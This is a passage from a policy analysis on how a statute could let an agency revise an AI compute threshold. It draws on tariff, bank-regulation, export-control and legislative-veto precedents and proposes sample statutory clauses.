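The increases included wheat, butter and pig iron. The cuts were on bran and similar animal feeds, paintbrush handles, two coal-tar chemicals and live bobwhite quail. When Coolidge halved the duty on quail in 1925, Time reported that Democrats, who liked to say the tariff was flexible only upward, were startled and then began to laugh again. (They had overlooked the bran, which he had cut the year before.)

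The President may have favored increases, or the evidence may have supported them. Businesses asked for increases more often, with applications seeking them for about 200 commodities and cuts for about 125. If the 38 changes had followed the same proportions, about 23 would have been increases, not 33. The costs may have justified the extra increases. But the commission had recommended a lower duty on sugar, a far more important product than quail, and Coolidge declined to make the cut. He could decline because the limit restricted the changes he could make but didn't require him to make any.

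The limit also determined most of the new duties. In about 25 of the 38 cases the President changed the rate by exactly 50%, so the new duty depended more on the limit Congress had set in 1922 than on the commission's detailed findings on what butter or methanol cost to produce. Where even 50% wasn't enough, the act let him base the duty on the price of the American product instead of the foreign one. For example, the duty on taximeters went from $3 plus 45% of the foreign value to $3 plus 27.1% of the American selling price. The commission lists this as an increase even though the percentage fell, because the American price was so much higher.

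Congress wrote that escape into the act deliberately. A compute statute could create the same escape by accident if it lets the agency redefine which computing counts, so Congress should set the counting rules in the statute along with the floor and ceiling.

The tariff power was also slow. In seven years the commission completed 47 of the 83 investigations it had begun. It struggled to get production costs from foreign companies and even to decide which American city was the main market for a product. If an AI agency had to prove what a model could do before moving the threshold, it might have similar trouble getting information from developers who keep their training methods secret.

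### The Supreme Court's approval

One of the increases reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928). The company had imported barium dioxide, a chemical on which Congress had set a duty of four cents a pound. The President had raised the duty to six cents, the most the act allowed. The company argued that Congress couldn't give him that power, but the Court disagreed.

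Chief Justice William Howard Taft compared the power to that of a commission setting railroad rates. Ballotpedia's *J.W. Hampton Jr. & Co. v. United States* quotes his opinion, which permits a delegation if Congress lays down "an intelligible principle" for the official to follow. Here the principle was to equalize costs of production. Taft's test, which courts still use, requires a principle but not a numerical limit. A band narrows a delegation, which may help in court, but an agency free to pick any number between 10^25 and 10^27 for any reason would still lack a principle to follow.

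As President, Taft had held a one-way power himself. According to a tariff history by the USITC (formerly the Tariff Commission), the 1909 tariff act let him add 25 percent to duties on goods from countries that discriminated against American exports, but did not let him reduce any duties.

### A different lean under the same limit

Congress kept the flexible tariff in the Tariff Act of 1930 but limited the President's role. The U.S. Tariff Commission's *Fourteenth Annual Report* (1930) explains that the commission now had to specify the new duty itself, and the President could only approve or reject it.

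The results were much more even. Hoover said in 1931 that half of the reorganized commission's reports in its first nine months had recommended no change, and that a little over half of the others involved reductions. The U.S. Tariff Commission's *Fifteenth Annual Report* (1931) covers 72 commodities on which the commission had reported to the President. Duties rose on only 12 of them.

The new procedure may have helped, but there was also more to cut, because the 1930 act had raised American tariffs to their highest level ever. The width of the band doesn't explain the difference, since the limit was 50% under both acts.

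### The bank band of 2018

Congress gave the Federal Reserve a different kind of band in 2018, when it rewrote the Dodd-Frank Act's threshold for stricter bank regulation. Banks with $250 billion or more in assets had to meet the stricter standards. For banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion, the Federal Reserve could apply as many of the standards as it found appropriate for financial stability or the banks' safety.

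In October 2019 the Federal Reserve loosened the rules for most banks in the band. It would test how they would fare in a severe recession every two years instead of every year, and they no longer had to run and publish their own stress tests. Most were also exempt from the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. Lael Brainard, a Fed governor, dissented, arguing that the changes went further than the 2018 law required.

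Silicon Valley Bank's parent company grew from about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to more than $211 billion two years later. The company was therefore well inside the band when the bank failed in March 2023, after depositors withdrew over $40 billion in a single day.

The Federal Reserve's review, led by Vice Chair Michael Barr and published that April, put the blame first on the bank's managers and directors. It also found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's problems and been slow to make it fix the ones they noticed, partly because of the 2019 rules and a less assertive style of supervision. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have had to meet the full liquidity requirement, and the review estimated that it would have fallen about 9% short in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. Because of the long transition for growing banks, the bank wasn't due for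 its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024.

The review didn't claim that stricter rules would have saved the bank, and the liquidity figures can't prove it. A shortfall would have given supervisors a clear violation to act on, but they had been slow to act on other problems. The episode does show that an agency can choose badly for years while staying within its limits. The Federal Reserve never left the band, so nobody could have sued it for doing so.

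The 2018 band did limit the damage a lenient Federal Reserve could do, because the Fed couldn't take a bank with $250 billion in assets out of the stricter system. A ceiling on a compute threshold would likewise keep the largest models covered, provided some models were above it.

### Planning for an agency that leans

Congress should assume that the agency may move the threshold to either end of the band and leave it there, as the President did with most of the tariffs he changed. It should therefore set the ceiling low enough that the law would still be useful there, and the floor high enough that the law would still be tolerable. The acceptable range is wider for a law that requires only reports than for one that requires permits, so a statute that requires both should probably have a separate band for each.

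The default rule matters too, because agencies often do nothing. Under the 2018 bank law, a bank in the band generally escaped the stricter standards unless the Federal Reserve decided to apply them. Under SB 1047, the 10^26 threshold would have stayed in place if the agency missed its deadline. A compute threshold should cover the models Congress meant to cover even if the agency does nothing, and the agency should have to give reasons for exempting any of them.

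Letting outsiders petition for a change in either direction is worth doing, but the tariff record suggests that it won't balance the agency by itself. People asked for lower duties on well over a hundred commodities and got five cuts. Wild game birds alone drew 117 separate requests.

An expiry date puts more pressure on the agency. When Congress let the President negotiate lower tariffs in 1934, it again limited cuts to 50%, but at first it granted the power for only three years. An AI agency that had spent three years moving the threshold in one direction would have to defend that record to get its power renewed. The clause should also specify which number applies if Congress lets the power lapse. If the agency's last number stays in force, a developer that likes it has good reason to lobby against renewal.

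## Making changes wait for notice to the legislature

Notice-and-wait delays an agency's change to a compute threshold so that Congress has a chance to stop it. A drafter can use it alone or add it to any of the other limits, such as a band, which restricts how far the agency can move the threshold.

The agency first finds that the threshold should change and sets out its reasons. It then reports the change to the congressional committees named in the statute and waits for a fixed period, such as 60 days. The change takes effect at the end of that period unless Congress has passed a law to stop it. With a 60-day wait, an agency that reported on March 1 that it was lowering the threshold from 10^26 operations to 3 × 10^25 could apply the new number from April 30.

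The length of the wait depends on how the statute counts days. As the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) explains, Congress can count every calendar day or only the days when it is in session. Sixty session days can easily take four or five months. Congress can also let part of a change take effect during the wait. An AI agency that lowered its threshold could require developers of the newly covered models to report safety incidents during the wait, but to pay for audits only after it ended.

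### Why one house of Congress can't veto a change

A simpler check would be to let either the House or the Senate vote a change down. Congress had written such vetoes into hundreds of statutes by the early 1980s, when an immigration case brought one before the Supreme Court.

Jagdish Chadha came to the United States on a student visa and stayed after it expired. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation because it would cause him extreme hardship. The law let either house of Congress overrule such a decision, and in December 1975 the House overruled the suspensions for Chadha and five others. It voted without debate, on a resolution members hadn't seen in print.

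In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the House had in effect made law, because its vote changed Chadha's legal rights. The Constitution requires both houses to pass a measure and present it to the President to make law. Two weeks later, the Court also rejected a veto by both houses acting without the President. It later struck down a veto held by a board of nine members of Congress, who could block plans for Washington's airports.

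A waiting period is lawful because Congress sets the delay in advance and can stop the change only by passing a new law. The *Chadha* opinion mentions with approval a 1934 statute that delayed new rules for civil lawsuits until Congress had held a full session. Congress has sometimes used such a wait to intervene, as in 1973, when it passed a law delaying proposed rules of evidence and then revised them.

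Waits that Congress can lengthen are riskier. One statute sets a 30-day wait but extends it automatically if both houses pass a resolution against the agency's action, to give the President time to sign or veto the resolution. The Congressional Research Service considers it unsettled whether such extensions are constitutional. A federal appeals court has also struck down a revised version of the airport board, partly because the board could delay the airports' plans. A compute statute should therefore set the wait at a fixed number of days that no committee can extend.

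Including a one-house veto anyway could leave Congress with less control than it expected. In *Chadha* the Court struck down the veto but left in place the Attorney General's power to suspend deportations, and lower courts have generally treated other statutes the same way. If Congress gave an AI agency wide discretion over the threshold because either house could veto a change, the agency would probably keep that discretion without the veto. Congress still enacted nearly 1,000 legislative vetoes between the decision and 2013, according to one survey. Agencies sometimes comply with them because congressional committees influence their budgets, but an agency determined to release developers from the law could ignore them.

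### Europe's three-month objection period

The EU AI Act has the kind of veto that *Chadha* forbids. Article 51(3) directs the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Under Article 97, the Commission first consults experts from the member states, then adopts the change and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either body can block the change by objecting within three months, and either can extend the period by another three. The change can take effect sooner if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

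An objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament, not just of those voting, or a qualified majority in the Council. Either body can also revoke the Commission's power. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either body opposes renewal.

The Commission has not changed the 10^25 threshold. But in July 2025 it published guidelines that use 10^23 operations as a rough test for whether a model counts as general-purpose, which determines whether the act's lighter duties apply. Neither Parliament nor the Council can veto guidelines. A drafter who wants the legislature to review every important number must write the procedure to cover all of them.

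The Commission can also designate an individual model as posing systemic risk even if the model is below the threshold. It therefore doesn't have to wait up to six months for the objection period to end before acting on a newly discovered danger. An American statute could include a similar power, which would make the wait matter less because the agency could deal with an urgent case immediately.

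### The delay that major rules already have

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 already requires federal agencies to send their rules to Congress. A "major" rule, broadly one with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million, generally can't take effect for 60 days. Congress can overturn any rule by passing a joint resolution, which the President must sign unless Congress overrides a veto. For a limited time, opponents can't filibuster the resolution in the Senate.

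A separate waiting period may still be needed, because a change to a compute threshold may not count as major. If an agency lowered the threshold to cover 50 more models, at a cost to developers of $1 million per model, the total would be only $50 million. In the Government Accountability Office's database of federal rules, the entry *Revisions to License Exception CTP* lists as "Non-Major" a March 2000 rule that raised thresholds for computer exports. Congress should therefore write the wait into the compute statute itself. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day delay isn't equivalent, because it doesn't require the Under Secretary to give Congress any special notice or justification.

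If Congress overturns a rule under the Congressional Review Act, the agency can't issue another rule in "substantially the same" form unless a later law authorizes it. Suppose Congress rejects a reduction from 10^26 to 10^25 because it thinks the evidence is weak. If better evidence appears a year later, the agency may not know whether it can lower the threshold to 2 × 10^25, or even try 10^25 again. A compute statute could avoid this problem by stating that rejecting one change doesn't prevent a later one based on new evidence.

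### Silence or approval

Under notice-and-wait, a change takes effect unless Congress passes a law to stop it. That is difficult, because a President who supports the change can veto the law. If every member votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives are enough to sustain the veto. The wait is more useful for drawing attention to a bad change and giving committees time to question the agency and persuade it to withdraw the change.

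U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition by rule, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution approving it became law, so the existing definition would stand if Congress did nothing. A bare majority of either house could block the change by voting no. Because the bill sets no special procedure for the vote, 41 senators could also block it with a filibuster.

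This gives the Secretary little power over the threshold. Congress can already change a definition by passing a law, so the clause mainly lets the Energy Department draft the change for Congress. The arrangement resembles California's, except that the Secretary isn't required to review the definition regularly.

Requiring approval does have one clear advantage here, since it lets Congress control who the bill covers. Congress has good reason to keep that control, because the bill would require developers to take part in a government testing program and hand over materials such as source code and model weights on request. A developer that didn't comply couldn't deploy its system and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The testing program would also give Congress evidence about whether the definition still worked, including a yearly plan that would have to address improvements in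 algorithmic efficiency.

In 1948 Congress began to require both houses to approve each suspension of deportation. A year later, according to the Supreme Court in *Chadha*, the House Judiciary Committee reported that this couldn't work for the thousands of cases that arrived every year. A compute threshold might need only one vote a year, but Congress can easily put off a technical change that few voters have heard of to deal with more urgent business, and the 10^26 threshold would stay in force in the meantime.

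If Congress wants to approve changes itself, the statute could guarantee a vote by bringing a resolution to the floor after 30 days and limiting debate. Congress could instead require approval only for large changes. For example, the agency could move the threshold by up to a factor of three after a 60-day wait, but would need a joint resolution to go further.

### The computer export law of 1997

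Congress made changes to a computing threshold wait for notice to the legislature in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998, which became law in November 1997. The law regulated exports of powerful computers to about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. American computers had been reaching users that export rules were meant to exclude. For example, Russia reportedly evaded U.S. rules to get 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*).

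The law measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), not a total amount of computing. A company that wanted to export a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to one of these countries had to notify the Commerce Department. If any of several agencies objected within ten days, the company needed a license.

The President could replace 2,000 with a higher or lower number. The amended text, reproduced in a note to *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, required a report to the Armed Services Committees of both houses, the Senate Banking Committee and the House International Relations Committee. The report had to cover whether other countries already sold computers between the old and new levels, what military uses such computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. It had to be unclassified but could have a classified supplement. An AI agency could use the same format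 to publish its reasons without revealing, say, which prompts had led a model to give instructions for making a pathogen.

At first, a new level could not take effect until 180 days after the report to Congress. President Clinton announced the first change on July 1, 1999, in the *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors*, citing the "extraordinarily rapid rate of technological change" in the industry. The report went to Congress on July 27, and the new level took effect on January 23, 2000.

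Nine days later the White House announced that the level would nearly double again. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (2000) said the six-month wait limited the government's ability to respond to new technology and asked Congress to cut it to one month. That October, Congress cut the wait to 60 days. The table gives the first five changes.

| Announced | Old and new level (MTOPS) | Required wait after report | Took effect | Days from announcement |
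|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1, 1999 | 2,000 to 6,500 | 180 days | January 23, 2000 | 206 |
| February 1, 2000 | 6,500 to 12,500 | 180 days | August 14, 2000 | 195 |
| August 3, 2000 | 12,500 to 28,000 | 180 days | February 26, 2001 | 207 |
| January 10, 2001 | 28,000 to 85,000 | 60 days | March 20, 2001 | 69 |
| January 2, 2002 | 85,000 to 190,000 | 60 days | March 5, 2002 | 62 |

The waits overlapped in early 2001. The increase to 28,000 took effect on February 26 and lasted 22 days, because the later increase to 85,000 had a shorter wait. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of Feburary 3, 2006* (2006) still includes the Commerce Department's instructions to exporters from that winter, with a different notification level for each of three periods.

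The wait also applied only to the notification level. On January 19, 2001, the Commerce Department raised the level above which a license was always required from 28,000 to 85,000 MTOPS, effective immediately. The same rule delayed the change to the notification level until March (Federal Register 2001). A compute statute with separate thresholds for reports and audits should specify whether the wait applies to changes in both.

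Clinton sent Congress the formal notice for the 85,000 level in a *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on Actions Concerning Digital Computer Exports* (2001), dated January 18, two days before he left office. The incoming administration therefore had two months to reconsider the change, and it let the change go ahead. Congress didn't stop any of the five increases.

The Clinton White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) concluded that controlling hardware was becoming ineffective, partly because buyers could link ordinary computers into powerful clusters, and asked Congress to repeal the waiting periods. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 provisions. So the executive branch had to keep raising the threshold and explaining each increase, even after it had concluded that the threshold no longer made sense.

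### What the reports to Congress left out

The President's reports were often poor. GAO reviewed the first in *Export Controls* (1999) and found that it covered only two of the three required subjects. The President's report acknowledged that computers between the old and new levels had significant military uses, such as designing advanced aircraft. But it discussed the economic importance of the American computer industry instead of assessing how those uses might harm national security.

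GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found the increase to 85,000 inadequately justified too. The justification for the increase to 190,000 was worse. The Bush administration's report had predicted that ten named companies would make computers of about that speed widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found only one making them. Commerce officials had not formally studied foreign supply because, they said, industry had made its case informally. The review that led to the increase had begun with a letter from an industry coalition. A report to Congress is weak protection against capture if the agency can fill it with claims from the firms it regulates.

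The Commerce Department disputed GAO's findings. The State Department conceded several shortcomings but argued that clusters had made the controls unworkable. The executive branch was probably right that the levels had to rise. In 1999 some single processors already exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, and McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000. But that doesn't justify every increase, or the size of each one. To raise the level from 85,000 to 190,000, the government needed evidence about computers in that range, and it didn't have much.

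GAO's criticism also came too late to be much use once the wait was shorter. Its 1999 review appeared 79 days before the change took effect, which gave Congress time to respond. Its 2001 findings appeared five days before the change, and its 2002 review almost five months after. On February 3, 2006, President Bush reported another new level to Congress. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found the report incomplete, but GAO published the review on June 30, months after a 60-day wait would have ended.

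Congress could require GAO to publish its assessment by the fortieth day of a 60-day wait, and require the agency to share its evidence with GAO before the wait begins. Making the change wait until GAO was satisfied would be riskier, because the head of GAO is an officer of Congress, and the Supreme Court has held that such officers can't carry out the laws. Appeals courts have allowed GAO to pause government contracts while it considers a losing bidder's protest, but they relied partly on the pause's limited length and the agency's power to override it.

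### What a delay costs

If the right threshold changes by a factor of r each year, a delay of d days puts the new number out of date by a factor of

r^(d ÷ 365)

by the time it takes effect. The table applies this to a fourfold yearly rate, the low end of Epoch AI's range for training runs, and to the faster rates estimated earlier.

| Delay | Fourfold a year | Fivefold a year | Sixfold a year | Tenfold a year |
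|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 60 days | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 180 days | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 2 years | 16 | 25 | 36 | 100 |

If compute grows fourfold a year, it roughly doubles during a 180-day wait. That delay is tolerable by itself, given how uncertain the right threshold is. But the rulemaking before it also takes time. If rulemaking lasts 18 months, the total delay is two years and the threshold is out of date by a factor of 16. Cutting the wait to 60 days reduces that factor only to about 10, so most of the improvement has to come from faster rulemaking.

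The agency could run the two periods at the same time by notifying Congress when it proposes the rule. At the same fourfold rate, the number would then be out of date by a factor of 8. Committees could comment while the agency was still willing to change its mind, though they would be reviewing a number that might not be final. If the final number differed much from the proposal, the statute could require a short second wait.

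Another way to make the wait less harmful is to choose a number that will be right when it takes effect. The Clinton administration did something like this in its early 2000 review, when it looked for levels that would last at least six months. An AI agency expecting the right threshold to double during the wait could announce a number twice as high. But this relies on a forecast, and forecasts can be wrong, as the prediction about the ten computer companies was. The risk is greater for a threshold that follows a fixed capability. Epoch AI's range for yearly efficiency gains, 2-fold to 50-fold, implies a change of 1.4-fold to 6.9-fold in 180 days, and 4-fold to 2,500-fold in two years. An agency can reasonably plan ahead for a short wait, but over two years it would mostly be guessing.

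### Making only one direction wait

Congress sometimes requires notice only when an agency loosens a control. The Arms Export Control Act authorizes the President to decide which weapons and related items belong on the United States Munitions List. Listing an item puts its export under strict controls. The sentence granting this power, in *22 U.S.C. § 2778*, doesn't require notice to Congress before an item is added. But since 2002, according to the U.S. Code's amendment notes, the President has had to notify the two foreign affairs committees 30 days before removing an item.

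The notice requirement applies even when an item moves to another control list. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record (2019), the State Department told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that it intended to transfer certain items to the Commerce Department's list. Commerce could still restrict their export, but Congress got notice because the items were leaving the stricter system. A compute statute could similarly require notice whenever an agency moves a model to a tier with fewer duties, as well as when it exempts one completely.

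Under the 1997 computer law, the President could add a country to the controlled group without waiting, but removing one took 120 days after a report to Congress. He couldn't remove some countries at all, including Russia and China. But the law imposed equally long waits for raising and lowering the speed level that triggered notice of an export. If tests had shown that a slower computer was dangerous in the wrong hands, the President would have had to wait before requiring notice of its export.

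The same asymmetry suits a compute threshold if the law requires only reports and incident notices. If increases waited 180 days and reductions waited 30, developers about to become exempt would have to keep filing reports for a few more months, at little cost. The longer wait would give GAO time to check the evidence before the law stopped covering any model. This check matters because restoring the old threshold can't always undo the effects of a mistaken increase. If a developer releases the weights of a dangerous model while it is exempt, people can keep copies after the threshold is restored.

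A mistaken reduction is easier to correct, because the agency or Congress can end the duty to report. But a needed reduction becomes less useful with each month of delay. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, a threshold that was right on the day of the report would be about three times too high after 180 days, but only 1.2 times too high after 30. A long wait would also give developers time to release models before the new duties began. Congress could reduce the incentive to do this by applying the duties, once in force, to any model still available.

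The main objection is that Congress would have less time to stop the agency from extending the law than from narrowing it. Congress can rarely pass a bill in 30 days. An agency could report a reduction in early December and have it in force before a new President took office on January 20. If the statute allows the agency to raise the threshold again, the new administration could reverse the reduction, but only after another rulemaking and the 180-day wait. It would help to let an increase take effect after 30 days if it reversed a reduction made in the past year and didn't go above the threshold in force before that reduction.

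Newly covered developers also need time to prepare, which is a reason to give them a later compliance date, but the agency doesn't have to delay every duty. For example, incident reporting could apply to a model after a 30-day wait, while its developer had another 90 days to write a full safety report.

The case for a quick reduction is much weaker under a permit law. A developer with a harmless model could lose its right to sell it after 30 days, while one that ought to be exempt would have to wait 180 days to start selling. In such a law, Congress could set equal waits for increases and reductions, or require its own approval for reductions, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill does for any new definition. For urgent cases, it could let the agency temporarily halt a single dangerous model without changing the threshold for everyone else.

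## Writing the standards, review duties and court checks

Suppose Congress lets an agency set the compute threshold anywhere from 10^25 to 10^27 operations, after a 60-day wait. The agency could obey both limits and still leave the threshold at 10^26 for ten years. It could also keep the number but change which operations count toward it, or exempt half the covered models one at a time. The rest of the clause has to address these possibilities.

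Arnold and Bernardo expect three obstacles to updating thresholds well: companies fear surprises, legislators fear overreach, and an agency may lack the staff or knowledge to choose well. Their recommendations to California in April 2025 included four parts that a federal clause also needs: a purpose clause, a list of the evidence and public input to consider, reviews on a predictable timetable, and an updater with enough staff and access to experts.

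### The purpose statement

A purpose statement should settle whether the threshold follows the largest training runs or a fixed level of danger. One of Arnold and Bernardo's samples avoids the choice. It would let updates cover only models that are "the most advanced models to date in at least one domain" or that "materially and substantially increase the risk" of a named harm. The world's best translation model would qualify under the first half, however harmless it was. That half makes sense in a law meant to give early warning, because nobody knows in advance what the most advanced models can do. In a law about mass-casualty weapons it invites overreach. A drafter of such a law could write:

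> (a) The Agency shall set the threshold at the number that best separates general-purpose models that could materially help a person kill or seriously injure more than 50 people from models that could not.

The phrase "general-purpose models" avoids the circular definition in the FRONTIER Act, under which only a model above the threshold can present catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Bernardo also suggest telling the regulator to exclude models that it "confidently believes" pose little or no material risk. The word "confidently" is worth keeping because it leaves models whose risk is uncertain under the law. Without it, an agency could exempt a model just because nobody had yet shown it to be dangerous.

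### Evidence the agency must find, not just consider

Statutes often list factors that an agency "shall consider," and lawyers argue about whether the agency may consider a factor and then ignore it. The Supreme Court faced this question in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about the money phone companies pay to subsidize service for poor and rural customers. The statute told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider whether a service was essential and whether most households already had it. The majority read these as conditions a service had to meet, while the dissent thought the FCC could trade one off against another.

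A compute statute can avoid the argument by requiring a finding:

> (b) The Agency may not change the threshold unless it finds, from published evidence, that the new number would serve the purpose in subsection (a) better than the old one. The evidence shall include tests of models trained with amounts of compute between the two numbers, where such models exist, and an estimate of how many developers the change would newly cover or release.

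A court can enforce a condition like this even when the agency stays within its numerical limits. In February 2026 President Trump imposed a 10% tariff on most imports under a 1974 law that allows up to 15% for up to 150 days. The Court of International Trade ruled against the tariff (Skadden, *US Trade Court Strikes Down Section 122 Tariffs*, 2026) because the economic conditions in the statute had not been properly satisfied (HSF Kramer, *Tariff alert CIT invalidates global Section 122 tariffs in major decision*). The ruling may not last, since an appeals court temporarily suspended it (Cooley, *Trade Court Rejects Section 122 Tariffs, Appeal Pending*, 2026).

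Each required finding also gives opponents something to sue over. If subsection (b) required tests but left out the words "where such models exist," a developer could block a reduction by pointing out that nobody had trained a model in the relevant range.

### A duty to review and a duty to act

An agency with a duty to review must decide whether the threshold is still right, but it may answer yes every time. A duty to act requires a new number once the agency finds that the old one has failed. The FRONTIER Act's two-year review covers only increases, and California's yearly review ends in a recommendation. A stronger clause would combine the two duties:

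> (c) By March 1 of each year, the Agency shall decide whether the threshold still serves the purpose in subsection (a), and shall publish its decision, evidence and reasons even if it keeps the same number. If the threshold no longer serves that purpose, the Agency shall issue a final rule changing it within 180 days.

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, lets courts compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. A court can therefore order an overdue review, but it generally can't dictate the result. For example, the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its air quality standards every five years and revise them as appropriate. Environmental groups sued when the EPA failed to decide whether to revise its standards for sulfur oxides. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1989), a federal appeals court held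 that a judge could order the EPA to decide but could not order it to revise the standards. The EPA decided in 1996 to keep them. Another court found its explanation inadequate in 1998, and the EPA adopted a stricter one-hour limit in 2010.

The second sentence of subsection (c) would shorten that sequence. Once the agency admitted that the threshold had failed, a court could order it to issue a rule, though the agency would still choose the number. An agency that wanted to avoid acting would have to publish reasons for finding the threshold adequate, and opponents could challenge those reasons.

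The 180-day deadline is ambitious. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) collects agency estimates of how long it takes to make a rule, which range from six months to more than four years. The Department of Transportation averages a year and a half, and the Food and Drug Administration averages three and a half years. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a threshold chosen at the start of a three-and-a-half-year rulemaking would be about 530 times too high by the end.

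Congress can speed this up. It can authorize interim final rules, which let an agency take comments after issuing a rule instead of before. It can also waive review by the White House's regulatory office, which typically adds several months to a significant rule, according to *Legal Considerations*. Agencies may already skip public comment for "good cause," and one relied on that exception for decades to issue weekly limits on farm products. But Van Arsdale and Frazier warn that a statutory deadline alone doesn't establish good cause, so the clause should grant the shortcut expressly:

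> (d) The Agency may issue an interim final rule and take comments afterward if the new number is within a factor of three of the number in force twelve months earlier.

Larger changes would still go through ordinary notice and comment. The public can catch mistakes, and a developer facing a tenfold reduction has a good claim to be heard first.

### If the agency misses the date

SB 1047 keeps the old thresholds by default, which prevents a gap in the law but favors anyone who benefits from delay. Congress could instead make the thresholds change automatically whenever a review is late, but Congress would then have to guess the right rate of change years in advance.

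A better default is to keep the number but suspend one of the agency's powers:

> (e) If the Agency does not publish a decision by the date in subsection (c), the threshold stays in force, and no increase may take effect until the Agency publishes the decision.

Developers that want a higher threshold would then have a reason to press the agency to finish, and the agency could still lower the threshold in an emergency. The rule has no effect when both the agency and the developers are content with an outdated threshold. Outsiders who wanted it changed would have to go to court or Congress.

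### Staff, data and advisers

An agency that hears only from developers above the threshold can't easily tell whether the threshold is too high. It needs some information about the models just below it:

> (f) The Agency may require a developer of any model trained with more than one-tenth of the threshold to report the model's total training compute and the results of any tests for the risks in subsection (a).

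With a threshold of 10^26, this would extend a small duty to developers of models above 10^25. Developers below the threshold might object, so the clause should let the agency use the power only for threshold reviews. Congress should also fund staff who can test models themselves. Without them, the agency would have to rely on what companies tell it, as the Commerce Department did when it relied on industry's informal claims about computer speeds.

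Outside experts can help, provided officials make the decision. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reads *Consumers' Research* as allowing private parties to advise on that condition. In that case, a private company owned by an association of phone carriers prepared the estimates behind the FCC's charges. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the estimates. The Court answered that the estimates couldn't take effect without the FCC's approval, and that it didn't matter how readily the FCC gave it.

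So the Constitution apparently tolerates an agency that nearly always accepts its advisers' numbers. Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent pointed out that industry insiders and groups that benefit from the subsidies held most of the seats on the company's board. A panel of AI developers recommending a threshold would have a similar conflict. The statute should therefore do what the Constitution doesn't:

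> (g) The Agency shall publish any outside recommendation on the threshold, with the financial interests of those who made it, and shall prepare its own estimate before reading the recommendation.

Congress would now have a harder time protecting the decision from politics by giving it to an independent commission. The *Modern Administrative Law 2026 Supplement* (2026) describes a group of 2026 Supreme Court rulings as having "dismantled" the protections that kept presidents from firing officials at independent agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve. A president who wants a different threshold can replace the commissioners, so published evidence and clear limits matter more than the type of agency.

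### What a court can check

A court can set aside a change if the agency ignored important evidence or gave reasons that don't support its choice. It won't usually decide whether the threshold should be 3 × 10^25 or 4 × 10^25. But if the agency's own tests showed that models at 3 × 10^25 could help a novice make a pathogen, and the agency raised the threshold to 10^27 without explaining why, a court would probably set aside the increase. The previous threshold would then normally apply again.

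The court also decides for itself what the statute means. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that judges must now exercise independent judgment. Congress can still give an agency discretion, and the Court describes a judge's job in such cases as "fixing the boundaries of the delegated authority" and making sure the agency reasoned properly within them (passage reproduced in National Review).

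*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to regulate "small electric motors," and in 2010 the department decided that these included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that anything above 1 horsepower wasn't small. A court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department, but today it would choose the better reading itself.

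In her *Loper Bright* dissent, Justice Elena Kagan asked, "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" and warned that courts would play a leading part in deciding. *Legal Considerations* argues that she somewhat overstated the danger, because an agency can still define a term when Congress expressly gives it that power. Writing "the Agency may set the threshold by rule" into the statute is therefore much safer than leaving "frontier model" vague and hoping the agency can fill in a number.

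Judicial review may favor developers, because a plaintiff in federal court must show an injury of its own. A company can easily show one if a lower threshold brings it under the law. A member of the public who fears a model exempted by a higher threshold may be unable to, since the harm is uncertain and would fall on everyone. The statute can help somewhat by making developers' reports public, because people have a stronger claim when they lose access to information the law entitles them to see. Letting state attorneys general sue would add plaintiffs, but they would still need to show an injury.

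### Whether the Constitution requires a floor and a ceiling

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress from giving it away. Since *J. W. Hampton*, the 1928 tariff case, the test has been whether the statute contains an intelligible principle for the agency to follow. The Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) calls the doctrine "remarkably lax." The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under it only twice, both times in 1935. One of those statutes let the President ban shipments of certain petroleum products but did not state when or why he should.

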